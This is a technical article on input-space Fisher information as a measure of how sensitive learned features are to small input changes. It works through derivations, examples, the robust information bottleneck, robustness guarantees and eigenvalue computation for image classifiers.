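# Fisher information as a measure of how sensitive features are to input changes, and its limits as a robustness criterion

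## What Fisher information with respect to an input measures

Fisher information measures how quickly a probability distribution changes when one of its parameters changes. Statisticians mostly use it to work out how precisely they can estimate an unknown parameter from data. Machine-learning researchers instead treat a model's input, such as an image, as the parameter, and the feature the model extracts from it as the random outcome. Fisher information then measures how sensitive the feature is to very small changes in the input. Low sensitivity resembles robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the model's answer, but researchers disagree about what should count as robustness. Some average Fisher information over directions and inputs, some look only at the most sensitive direction, and others require a guarantee that covers every change up to a stated size.

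Researchers who study robustness worry most about adversarial perturbations, which are small changes δ chosen so that a classifier gives a different answer for x + δ than for x. Without a limit on δ, an adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by replacing every pixel. The definition therefore includes a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a limit ε, so the adversary may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Limits in the two norms are hard to compare. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 and tested them with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. An image from CIFAR-10, one of their datasets, has 32 by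 32 pixels in three colours, so it has d = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. The training limit lets an adversary change every value by 0.031, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. The test limit allows less than a third of that length, but it lets the adversary change a single value by 0.5.

A perturbation can also raise the classifier's loss (its training error score) without changing the most probable class. Wei and colleagues call this a "pseudo-attack". For example, if a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.105 to 0.511, but the classifier still gives the correct answer. Fisher information reflects changes in the probabilities, whether or not the answer changes.

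### From a random feature to its Fisher information

A feature needs some randomness to have a distribution that depends on the input. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, define a feature T as a random function of the input, drawn from a distribution p(t|x) for each input x. The randomness may be noise that a designer adds to a computed quantity, or it may come from a classifier's output probabilities, if one treats the predicted label as a draw from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use labels of this sort and stress that the randomness is in the model's output distribution, not in its weights or inputs.

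The basic ingredient is the score, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the input:

s(t, x) = ∇ₓ log p(t|x) = ∇ₓ p(t|x) / p(t|x).

The score is a vector with d entries, one for each input value, and each entry is the relative rate of change in the probability of the outcome t. If the entry for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of t by about 2%. At any fixed input, the score averages to zero over the outcomes, because some outcomes can only become more probable if others become less so. Fisher information uses squares, which do not cancel in this way.

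The Fisher matrix is the expected outer product of the score with itself,

F(x) = E[s(T, x) s(T, x)ᵀ],

where the expectation runs over the feature noise, that is, over draws of T from p(t|x) with x held fixed. F(x) has d rows and d columns. For a direction u of length 1, the number uᵀF(x)u is the expected square of the score's component along u, so it measures the sensitivity of the feature to a small move in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) is the largest value this number can take.

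Pointwise Fisher information Φ(x) is the trace of F(x), which equals E‖s(T, x)‖², the expected squared length of the score. This step involves no new average. The trace is a sum over d perpendicular directions, so on a CIFAR-10 image Φ(x) adds up 3,072 directional sensitivities. Only the last quantity, average Fisher information, brings in the distribution of inputs:

Φ(T|X) = E[Φ(X)].

Φ(T|X) averages first over the feature noise at a fixed input, then over the inputs. Pensia and colleagues use it to measure sensitivity and penalise it in a training objective called the robust information bottleneck.

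All of these quantities depend on the units of the input. Storing the same image with values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 shrinks every entry of the score by a factor of 255, and Φ(x) by a factor of about 65,000. A value of Φ(x) therefore means little without the scale of the data.

The more familiar Fisher information in deep learning uses the gradient of log p(y|x; θ) with respect to the weights θ rather than the input x, so its matrix has a row for every weight. Zhang and colleagues mention its role in natural gradient descent, a training method that adjusts each step to how strongly the weights affect the output. Pensia and colleagues contrast their own use of Fisher information with that of Achille and Soatto, who used it to study how much a network's weights memorise the training data. A model can have a low value of one kind of Fisher information and a high value of the other, as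 the logistic feature below shows.

Information theorists also use the name "Fisher information" for J(X) = E‖∇ₓ log p(X)‖², which measures how steeply the density of the inputs varies and involves no feature. Pensia and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, Φ(T|X) = J(X|T) − J(X), where J(X|T) is the same quantity for the distribution of inputs given the feature, averaged over features. Sensitivity is therefore how much observing T sharpens the distribution of X, on average.

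### Why Fisher information appears in the KL divergence

The reason to read F(x) as sensitivity is its link to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the feature at x and at x + δ it is

KL = E[log p(T|x) − log p(T|x+δ)], with T drawn from p(t|x).

The divergence between the two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are the same. Zhang and colleagues expand it for a classifier with finitely many classes. The argument for a continuous feature is the same, with integrals in place of sums.

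Start with the second-order Taylor expansion of the log-probability around x:

log p(t|x+δ) = log p(t|x) + δᵀs(t, x) + ½ δᵀH(t, x)δ + a remainder of order ‖δ‖³,

where H(t, x) is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(t|x) with respect to x. Putting this into the divergence cancels log p(t|x) and leaves

KL = −δᵀE[s(T, x)] − ½ δᵀE[H(T, x)]δ + a remainder of order ‖δ‖³.

The first-order term is zero because E[s(T, x)] is zero. This expectation is the sum over t of p(t|x) · ∇ₓp(t|x)/p(t|x), which simplifies to the sum of the gradients ∇ₓp(t|x). That sum is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is 1 at every input, so its gradient is zero. The same result follows from the divergence itself, which is never negative and is zero at δ = 0. It therefore has a minimum there, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum.

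For the second-order term, the quotient rule gives

H(t, x) = ∇ₓ²p(t|x)/p(t|x) − s(t, x)s(t, x)ᵀ.

The expectation of the first part is the second derivative of the total probability, which is again zero. The expectation of the second part is −F(x). The two minus signs cancel, and

KL = ½ δᵀF(x)δ + R₃(δ), with R₃(δ) of order ‖δ‖³.

Swapping the two distributions inside the divergence changes the remainder but not the quadratic term.

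This derivation twice moves a derivative past a sum or an integral, which is harmless with finitely many classes and smooth probabilities. For continuous features, Pensia and colleagues assume that the densities are twice differentiable and have tails that decay quickly enough, and they note that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise ensures this. Without this assumption, the formula for F(x) can fail. For example, let T be uniform on the interval from x to x + 1. The density inside the interval is 1 for every x, so the score is zero and the formula gives zero sensitivity. Yet for any δ > 0, the outcomes between x and x + δ are possible at x and impossible at x + δ, so the KL divergence is infinite by the definition in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020). The formula fails here because the edges of the interval move with x.

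Even where the assumptions hold, the expansion establishes only that, along a direction u, the divergence divided by ‖δ‖² tends to ½uᵀF(x)u as δ → 0. Zhang and colleagues bound the remainder by a multiple of ‖δ‖³, provided that the third derivatives of the divergence stay below some constant, but F(x) does not determine that constant. At a budget of 8/255 or 0.5, the remainder may be negligible or may dominate, and this has to be checked by other means.

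### Gaussian, logistic and softmax features

The simplest example is a linear feature with standard normal noise, T = AX + N. Up to a constant, log p(t|x) is −½‖t − Ax‖², so the score is Aᵀ(t − Ax), which is AᵀN. Hence

F(x) = Aᵀ E[NNᵀ] A = AᵀA, and Φ(x) = ‖A‖²_F,

the squared Frobenius norm of A, meaning the sum of its squared entries. Neither depends on x, so Φ(T|X) has the same value as Φ(x). The KL divergence is exactly ½‖Aδ‖² with no remainder, which makes this the one example of the three in which the local formula holds at every distance. It also provides a check on the identity with J. For a single normally distributed input with variance v and T = aX + N, J(X) is 1/v and J(X|T) is 1/v + a², and the difference is a², as it should be.

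If A multiplies the first of two inputs by 3 and the second by 0.1, then F(x) has 9 and 0.01 on its diagonal, and Φ(x) = 9.01. Moving the first input by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.045, while moving the second by the same amount gives 0.00005, which is 900 times less. Pensia and colleagues mistakenly write the divergence for a step of length ε in any direction u as ½ε²Φ(x), when the exact quadratic term is ½ε²uᵀF(x)u. The last step of their proof has an equals sign, but the justification below it supports only "at most". Their formula would give about 0.045 for both moves, which is a correct upper bound but some 900 times too large as an estimate for the second input.

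A logistic feature takes the value +1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)) and −1 otherwise. The score is (1 − p)w for the outcome +1 and −pw for −1. Weighting the squares by their probabilities gives

F(x) = [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] wwᵀ = p(1 − p) wwᵀ, so Φ(x) = ‖w‖² p(1 − p).

The output is sensitive to the input only along w. With ‖w‖ = 2, Φ(x) is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99, so Φ(x) can be low because the weights are small or because the output is confident. Pensia and colleagues point out that penalizing Φ(x) therefore encourages confident predictions.

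Differentiating with respect to w instead of x gives the Fisher information about the weights. Its trace is ‖x‖² p(1 − p), which grows with the size of the input rather than the size of the weights.

For the logistic feature, the quadratic term is an approximation whose error shrinks with δ. For a single input with w = 1, at a point where p = 0.9, setting δ = 0.1 gives a quadratic term of 0.000450 and an exact divergence of 0.000438. Halving δ divides the quadratic term by four and the gap between the two by about eight.

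A softmax output generalises this to K classes. The network computes K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, and the probability of class k is exp(f_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the K-by-d matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. (It has nothing to do with the information theorists' J(X) above.) Then the score for class k is Jᵀ(e_k − p), where e_k is the vector with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere and p is now the vector of class probabilities. The expected outer product of e_k − p with itself is the covariance matrix of a random label, diag(p) − ppᵀ, and so

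F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Zhang and colleagues derive this form and describe F(x) as a variance of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. If all the logits have the same gradient at x, a small change in x changes them all equally, so the probabilities stay the same and F(x) is zero, however large the gradient. With two classes, the formula reduces to the logistic one, where w is the difference between the two logit gradients.

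Zhang and colleagues also observe that F(x) has rank at most K. The tight upper bound is K − 1, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. So for a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues of F(x) are nonzero. Moving the input perpendicular to the corresponding eigenvectors does not change the output distribution to first order.

### The role of the noise

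In practice, many features are deterministic functions of the input, T = g(x). If such a feature is continuous, it has no finite Fisher information, because all the probability at x sits on the single point g(x) and there is no density to differentiate. No finite matrix F(x) can make ½δᵀF(x)δ match the KL divergence either. Whenever g(x + δ) differs from g(x), the distributions of T at the two inputs share no outcome, so the divergence between them is infinite, however small δ is.

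Adding noise repairs the definition. Let T = g(x) + σN, with N standard normal and σ the same at every input, and let G be the Jacobian of g at x. The log-probability is −‖t − g(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, the score is Gᵀ(t − g(x))/σ², which equals GᵀN/σ, and

F(x) = GᵀG/σ², with Φ(x) = ‖G‖²_F/σ².

A feature whose squared Jacobian norm is 4 has Φ(x) = 4 when σ = 1, 400 when σ = 0.1 and 40,000 when σ = 0.01, although the network is the same in all three cases. A designer who adds noise only to compute the measure can therefore obtain any positive value by choosing σ. Comparisons between two inputs or two directions remain valid for one feature with one σ, because σ² cancels from the ratio. Comparing two different features requires a reason for their noise levels to match. If the noise is part of the system and whatever uses T receives only the noisy value, the objection does not apply, because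 Φ(x) then describes the feature that the system uses.

The noise level can also vary with the input. In Pensia and colleagues' neural networks each component of T has a mean μⱼ(x) and a standard deviation σⱼ(x), and the network computes both. The score then picks up terms in the gradient of σⱼ, and for their experiments on handwritten digits they estimated the resulting integral from a single random draw. It has a closed form:

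Φ(x) = Σⱼ (‖∇μⱼ(x)‖² + 2‖∇σⱼ(x)‖²) / σⱼ(x)².

A network can lower this by making its means flatter in x, and also by making its noise larger.

For most classifiers in use, the scale of the logits plays much the same part as σ, because they report the most probable class and never draw a label at random. This holds even though the probabilities come with the model and nobody has to add noise. For example, the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2 has Φ(x) = 0.36 at an input where p = 0.9. Doubling w raises p to 0.988 and halving w lowers it to 0.75, but both changes lower Φ(x) to 0.19. The more probable class at every input is the same under all three sets of weights.

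## The case for average Fisher information

Pensia and colleagues wanted to control robustness while a feature is being learned, rather than check for it afterwards. A constant feature is perfectly robust but useless, so training has to weigh sensitivity against how informative the feature is about the label Y. Φ(T|X) works for this because it reduces sensitivity to a single number that can go straight into a training objective. They justify the choice by its mathematical properties and by a proof that a low value protects most inputs from sufficiently small perturbations.

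### The robust information bottleneck

Their starting point was the information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, which uses mutual information. The mutual information I(T;X) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of T and X and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if they are independent, and it grows as T reveals more about X. The information bottleneck chooses p(t|x) to minimise

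I(T;X) − γ I(T;Y), with γ > 0.

A low I(T;X) means the feature T compresses the input X, and a high I(T;Y) means T keeps the information relevant to the label Y. T depends on Y only through X.

Pensia and colleagues put robustness in the place of compression. They propose two objectives, and both are to be minimised over p(t|x):

−I(T;Y) + βΦ(T|X), or mmse(Y|T) + βΦ(T|X).

Here mmse(Y|T) is the smallest mean squared error achievable when predicting Y from T. Mutual information suits class labels because it bounds the error rate of the best guess, while squared error suits continuous labels. The constant β sets how much relevance the designer will give up for a lower Φ(T|X).

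The type of feature determines the form of the penalty. For a linear feature with standard normal noise, the penalty is β‖A‖²_F, the familiar penalty on squared weights. For a logistic feature, it is β‖w‖² times the average of p(1 − p). Pensia and colleagues consider it an advantage that a designer doesn't have to pick a penalty by hand.

### Changes to the feature and to the input

Replacing T with f(T) does not change Φ(T|X) if f is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse. The density of f(T) is p(t|x) divided by |det ∇f(t)|, which does not depend on x, so the score stays the same. For example, T = x + N and 2T both have Φ(x) = 1, because doubling T also doubles its noise. Without this property, a designer could make a feature look more robust just by changing its units. Doubling x before adding the same noise, however, creates a new feature with a better signal-to-noise ratio, and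 its Φ(x) is 4.

Rescaling the input changes Φ(T|X), which Pensia and colleagues also regard as an advantage. Suppose preprocessing multiplies the second input by 0.1, so that x₂′ = 0.1x₂. The feature T = x₂ + N is then 10x₂′ + N, and its Fisher information rises from 1 to 100. Mutual information does not change, because the rescaling is one-to-one. But an adversary who changes the stored value by 0.1 now moves the mean of T by 1 instead of 0.1. In a two-class simulation, Pensia and colleagues found that the standard bottleneck gave the same direction however tightly they limited I(T;X), while the direction from the robust bottleneck changed as they tightened its constraint. The advantage depends on taking the gradient with respect to the values that the adversary can change. If the adversary acts on the raw input, before the preprocessing, the relevant Fisher information is still 1.

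Another property concerns predictions. If Ŷ is a prediction computed from T, then Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(T|X), so a classifier built on a feature with low Fisher information also has low Fisher information. Pensia and colleagues prove this through the identity with J, but there is a more direct argument. The probability of a prediction ŷ is the integral of p(ŷ|t)p(t|x) over t. Differentiating with respect to x and dividing by p(ŷ|x) gives

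s(ŷ, x) = E[s(T, x) | Ŷ = ŷ],

with x held fixed. The score of the prediction is therefore an average of the scores of the features that lead to it. The squared length of an average is at most the average squared length, and the inequality follows.

For example, T = x + N has Φ(x) = 1 everywhere. If Ŷ is the sign of T, its Fisher information is 0.64 at x = 0 and 0.13 at x = 2. This Ŷ is a random prediction computed from one draw of T. The inequality does not cover a system that draws T many times and reports the most frequent class, because its output does not depend on any single draw. Pensia and colleagues need a separate argument for such a system, which they give in Lemma 8.

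### Mutual information, noise and accuracy

A robust feature might still keep a great deal of irrelevant information about the input. Pensia and colleagues show that a limit on Φ(T|X) prevents this. If h(X) is the entropy of the input, −E log p(X), then

I(X;T) ≤ h(X) − (d/2) log[2πe d / (Φ(T|X) + J(X))].

This is why the later version of their paper drops the separate penalty on I(T;X) that the first version included in one of its objectives. The bound is exact for a single normal input with variance v and the feature T = aX + N, where both sides equal ½ log(1 + a²v).

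A compressed feature is not necessarily robust. With v = 1 and a = 1, the mutual information is ½ log 2 = 0.35 nats and Φ(T|X) is 1. With v = 0.0001 and a = 100, the mutual information is still 0.35 nats, but Φ(T|X) is 10,000. Both features carry the same amount of information about their inputs, but the second responds far more strongly to a change of a given size.

Φ(T|X) also has a link to random noise. Let Z be standard normal noise, independent of everything else, and let τ be a small variance. Then

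I(X;T) − I(X + √τ Z; T) = ½τΦ(T|X) + a remainder smaller than order τ.

The proof uses de Bruijn's identity, by which adding noise of variance τ to X raises its entropy by about ½τJ(X). The same noise raises the entropy of X given T by about ½τJ(X|T). Mutual information is the first entropy minus the second, so it falls by about ½τ(J(X|T) − J(X)), which is ½τΦ(T|X). With v = 1, a = 2 and τ = 0.01, the formula gives a loss of 0.0200, and the exact loss is 0.0194. Here T is computed from the clean input, and noise is added only to the copy of X that T is compared with. The loss therefore measures how much of the information in T concerns very fine detail of X, not how T would change if an adversary changed X.

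The last property is a supposed trade-off with accuracy. Pensia and colleagues cite a version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a parameter from data. For a single input it gives

mmse(X|T) ≥ 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X)).

They conclude that high robustness leads to lower accuracy. But the parameter here is the input, so the inequality limits how well T can recover X, not how well it can recover the label. For example, suppose the classes are centred at −10 and +10, the inputs within each class are normal with variance 1, and T = 0.5X + N. Then Φ(T|X) is only 0.25, and T leaves about 80% of the variance in X within each class unexplained. Yet the sign of T gives the wrong class only about four times in a million. High robustness lowers accuracy only where the label depends on details of the input that a robust feature has to blur.

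### The solution for Gaussian data

The best feature has no known formula for most distributions, but Pensia and colleagues solve the problem when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. They show that an optimal T can then be chosen to be jointly Gaussian with X, so it is enough to consider T = AX + N. The earlier proof for the standard bottleneck relies on rescaling X freely, which doesn't work here because Φ(T|X) depends on the scale of X. Pensia and colleagues instead adapt a technique by Geng and Nair, giving a full proof for the mutual-information objective and a sketch for squared error.

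The squared-error objective has a simple solution if the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance σₓ². Let Σ_xy be the matrix of covariances between inputs and labels, and let λᵢ and uᵢ be the nonzero eigenvalues and the unit eigenvectors of Σ_xyΣ_xyᵀ. A large λᵢ means that the input's component along uᵢ covaries strongly with the labels. The optimal features are

Tᵢ = (√cᵢ/σₓ) uᵢᵀX + Nᵢ,

where the strengths cᵢ remain to be found. After one observes Tᵢ, a fraction 1/(1 + cᵢ) of the variance along uᵢ is still unknown. This adds λᵢ/(σₓ²(1 + cᵢ)) to the squared error, while the penalty adds βcᵢ/σₓ². The factor 1/σₓ² is common to both, so each cᵢ minimises

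λᵢ/(1 + cᵢ) + βcᵢ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives cᵢ = √(λᵢ/β) − 1 if λᵢ ≥ β. If λᵢ < β, the sum increases with cᵢ for all cᵢ ≥ 0, so the best choice is cᵢ = 0 and the feature disappears.

Suppose two independent inputs have variance 1 and the two labels are Y₁ = 2X₁ + noise and Y₂ = X₂ + noise. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the features are √c₁X₁ + N₁ and √c₂X₂ + N₂. In the table, the added error is the squared error beyond what remains when X is known exactly.

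| β | c₁ | c₂ | Average Fisher information | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The feature based on X₂ is gone once β reaches 1, and at β = 4 only noise is left. Zaidi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the standard Gaussian bottleneck, where features also enter or leave one at a time at critical values of the trade-off constant. Those critical values don't depend on the units of the input. But in the robust bottleneck, storing the inputs on a scale that runs to 255 instead of 1 multiplies every λᵢ, and so every critical β, by about 65,000.

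The solution shows that the objective sensibly drops the directions that help prediction least. But the solution can't show whether averaging over inputs hides anything, because a linear feature with constant noise has the same Φ(x) at every input.

### Estimating the penalty in a neural network

In their neural networks, Pensia and colleagues write each of the feature's K components as Tⱼ = μⱼ(x) + σⱼ(x)Nⱼ. The randomness then comes from a separate noise variable, Nⱼ, so they can differentiate through the sampling step.

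The relevance term, mmse(Y|T), has to be approximated because its exact value depends on the average label for every value of T, which is unknown. A second function therefore predicts Y from T, and its squared error serves as an upper bound. For class labels, the corresponding bound on mutual information leads to the usual cross-entropy loss. Φ(T|X) needs no such bound, since one can estimate it directly by drawing T at each training input, computing the squared length of the score and averaging over the inputs. A single draw per input gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average and takes one backward pass through the network. The closed form has no sampling noise, but it requires a separate gradient for each of the K means and K standard deviations, or 20 gradients per input when K = 10.

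Training with the penalty also takes extra time and memory. The penalty already contains derivatives with respect to x, and gradient descent has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights θ, which produces mixed second derivatives such as ∇_θ∇ₓμⱼ(x). Software can handle these without storing the whole matrix, but it must differentiate through the gradient calculation. Pensia and colleagues acknowledge that this may take a lot of computation when the input has many dimensions.

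Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2022), in *ITSA*, considered it prohibitive for stereo matching, the task of estimating depth from two images of the same scene. They wanted networks trained on synthetic images to work on real ones, and they reported that a cheaper penalty helped. Their method computes a feature z at the input x, moves the input a fixed distance ε along the gradient of z,

x* = x + ε∇ₓz/‖∇ₓz‖,

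and adds ‖z* − z‖₂ to the loss, where z* is the feature at x*. The network processes x* like any other input, so training needs no second derivatives.

To justify this, Chuah and colleagues split Φ(x), the average squared length of the score, into the square of the average length plus the variance of the length. They approximate the average length by comparing the feature's distributions at x and x*. For a deterministic feature, they set the variance to zero and measure the distance between z and z*. But the variance does not approach zero if a deterministic feature is treated as the limit of noisy ones. Let T = g(x) + σN, with a single component whose gradient has length G. The score has length G|N|/σ, and the variance of this length is 36% of Φ(x) at every σ. This variance grows without limit as σ shrinks.

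The penalty makes more sense as a direct limit on how far the feature moves. For a small step of size ε in direction u, ‖z* − z‖² is about ε²σ²uᵀF(x)u if the feature has constant noise σ. The penalty therefore limits sensitivity in one direction at each input, whereas Φ(x) sums it over d directions. That direction is also hard to choose, because ∇ₓz is a single vector only if z has one component. Summing the gradients of several components can cancel the direction in which the feature is most sensitive. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0.1) sum to (0, 0.1), which points along the second input, although both components respond far more strongly to the first.

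### A guarantee for most inputs

None of this yet shows that low Fisher information keeps a classifier's answer the same. Pensia and colleagues link the two through the KL divergence. Their Lemma 7 mistakenly puts the divergence at about ½ε²Φ(x) for a step of length ε in any direction. The linear feature with A = (1, 0) is a simple counterexample. It has Φ(x) = 1, so the lemma gives ½ε² for a step along the second axis, but T does not depend on x₂, so the divergence is 0.

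The proof supports only the upper bound

KL ≤ ½ε²Φ(x) + a remainder smaller than order ε².

With more than one input, uᵀF(x)u cannot equal Φ(x) in every direction u unless Φ(x) is zero. The sum of uᵀF(x)u over d perpendicular directions is Φ(x), but it would be dΦ(x) if every term equaled Φ(x). Lemma 8 requires only the upper bound.

Lemma 8 concerns a classifier that applies a fixed rule g to the random feature T and outputs f(x), the class that g(T) gives most often. The margin m(x) is the probability of this class minus that of the runner-up. The aim is to show that a large margin survives any perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

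The argument starts from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. When x moves to x + δ, the reported class may lose probability and a rival may gain some. Together these two changes are at most twice the total variation, so the margin falls by at most that much. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most √(KL/2), which limits the fall to √(2KL). The KL divergence between the distributions of g(T) is at most the divergence between those of T, because applying the same rule to both cannot make them easier to tell apart. Putting in the corrected Lemma 7 gives

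fall in margin ≤ √(ε²Φ(x) + R),

where R is the remainder. If m(x) is larger than the right-hand side, the reported class stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε.

To get a statement about Φ(T|X), Pensia and colleagues square this bound and average it over inputs. The mean squared fall is then at most ε²Φ(T|X) + R. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean a exceeds η with probability at most a/η. So the squared fall exceeds η for at most a share (ε²Φ(T|X) + R)/η of the inputs. Every other input whose margin is above √η keeps its class, and therefore

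P(class unchanged for all ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) ≥ P(m(X) > √η) − (ε²Φ(T|X) + R)/η.

With Φ(T|X) = 4 and η = 0.25, the relevant inputs are those with a margin above 0.5. Ignoring R, the deduction at ε = 0.1 is 0.01 × 4/0.25 = 0.16. If 95% of inputs have such a margin, the classifier is robust on at least 79% of all inputs. At ε = 0.3, the deduction is 1.44, which exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any robustness.

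Choosing another η can help only when ε is below 1/√Φ(T|X), because a margin cannot exceed 1 and η must therefore be below 1. For Φ(T|X) = 4, this limit is 0.5. On CIFAR-10 images, the maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. The lemma can cover all of them only if Φ(T|X) is below about 0.33.

The linear feature T = 2X + N, with a single standard normal input X and the sign of T as the predicted class, shows how loose the argument is. Φ(x) is 4 at every input and R is exactly zero. The reported class is the sign of x, so the true share of robust inputs is the share with |x| > ε. The table compares this share with Lemma 8 and with the condition m(x) > ε√Φ(x) from the step before averaging.

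| ε | Lemma 8 with η = 0.25 | Condition checked at each input | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.3 | no guarantee | 67% | 76% |

Most of the loss comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean of the squared fall. Someone who can compute Φ(x) at each input would do better to check the condition input by input than to average first.

R is a more serious problem for nonlinear features. Pensia and colleagues assume that third derivatives are bounded uniformly over all inputs, so that R shrinks faster than ε² uniformly as well. But the lemma doesn't give a value for R at any particular ε, so the deduction of 0.16 could be too small for a real network. The lemma therefore can't be used to certify robustness at a stated budget unless someone bounds R separately.

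The derivation also doesn't require the trace. It uses Φ(x) only as an upper bound on uᵀF(x)u, and the largest eigenvalue of F(x) is also an upper bound, never larger than Φ(x) and often much smaller. For a random label from a ten-class softmax classifier, F(x) has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so Φ(x) can be up to nine times the largest one. Replacing Φ(T|X) with the average of the largest eigenvalue would then reduce the deduction by up to a factor of nine.

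## The case for the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix

An adversary can put the whole perturbation into one direction, so a feature that barely responds in 3,071 directions is still fragile if it responds strongly in the remaining one. On this view, the right local measure of sensitivity is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of F(x), rather than the trace Φ(x). The idea came from work on adversarial attacks. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the eigenvectors of F(x) to construct adversarial perturbations and the eigenvalues to detect them. Later researchers tried to keep the largest eigenvalue small during training or reported it as a robustness score.

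### The most sensitive direction

Zhao and colleagues look for the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that changes the output distribution most, as measured by the KL divergence. For small δ the divergence is ½δᵀF(x)δ plus a remainder, so they maximise δᵀF(x)δ. F(x) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0, and any perturbation is a combination δ = c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d. Since F(x)vᵢ = λᵢvᵢ,

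δᵀF(x)δ = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d² ≤ λ₁(c₁² + … + c_d²) = λ₁‖δ‖₂² ≤ λ₁ε².

Both inequalities become equalities when the adversary uses the whole budget along the leading eigenvector v₁, so that δ is εv₁ or −εv₁. To second order, the largest divergence within the budget is therefore ½ε²λ_max.

The argument for the leading eigenvector, v₁, is the inequality above. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a perturbation along v₁ is "optimal", meaning that the network does not shrink it between input and output when length is measured by Fisher information at both ends. But this theorem doesn't favour v₁, because the Fisher length of a small input change is by definition the length of the output change it produces, so the property holds in every direction.

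Their detector relies on adversarial inputs having larger eigenvalues than ordinary inputs. It is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on the 20 largest eigenvalues of F(x) to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones. Both datasets in their detection tests have ten classes, so F(x) has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and at least 11 of the 20 are zero apart from rounding error. The logistic feature suggests why the remaining eigenvalues might be informative. Its only nonzero eigenvalue peaks where the two classes are equally likely, so an attack that stops just past that point leaves the input near the peak. But an attack that continues until the wrong class has probability 0.99 reduces the eigenvalue to 4% of its peak.

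### Computing the eigenvalue without the full matrix

For a CIFAR-10 image, F(x) has about 9.4 million entries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has about 23 billion, which would fill some 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Fortunately, nobody needs to write the matrix down. Let q_k be the score for class k, let Q be the d-by-K matrix with columns q₁, …, q_K, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of class probabilities. Then

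F(x) = p₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + p_Kq_Kq_Kᵀ = QΛQᵀ.

Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both work with a K-by-K matrix instead,

P = Λ^½QᵀQΛ^½,

whose entry in row j and column k is √(p_jp_k) times the dot product of q_j and q_k. To see that P has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F(x), write M = QΛ^½, so that F(x) = MMᵀ and P = MᵀM. If Pb = λb with λ > 0, then

F(x)(Mb) = M(MᵀMb) = λMb.

So Mb is an eigenvector of F(x) with the same eigenvalue. If b has length 1, then Mb/√λ also has length 1.

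For the logistic feature with ‖w‖ = 2 and p = 0.9, the scores are 0.1w and −0.9w. P then has 0.036 and 0.324 on its diagonal and −0.108 off the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are 0.36 and 0. P always has a zero eigenvalue, because the scores average to zero and so P maps the vector with entries √p_k to zero. The trace of P is Φ(x), so this small matrix provides both measures.

The method requires K gradients, one per class, then about dK² multiplications to form P and about K³ to solve it. This takes little computation for ten classes, but for a thousand, the gradients and the storage for Q become the main burden.

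Power iteration avoids forming even P. It starts from some vector b, replaces b with F(x)b, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each step needs only

F(x)b = p₁(q₁ᵀb)q₁ + … + p_K(q_Kᵀb)q_K,

so it takes K dot products and a weighted sum. A step multiplies the component along vᵢ by λᵢ, so the leading component gradually dominates. If the second eigenvalue is 90% of the first, its component takes about 22 steps to shrink tenfold relative to the leading one.

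The result of the iteration can depend on the starting vector. Zhao and colleagues start from a random vector, which has a nonzero component along v₁ with probability 1. Zhang and colleagues start from the score of the most probable class to save time, but this can fail. Suppose a classifier with two inputs gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their logits have gradients (0, 1), (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Then F(x) has 3.6 and 0.24 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score of the most probable class is (0, 0.4), which is an eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue, so the iteration stops at once and returns 0.24 instead of 3.6.

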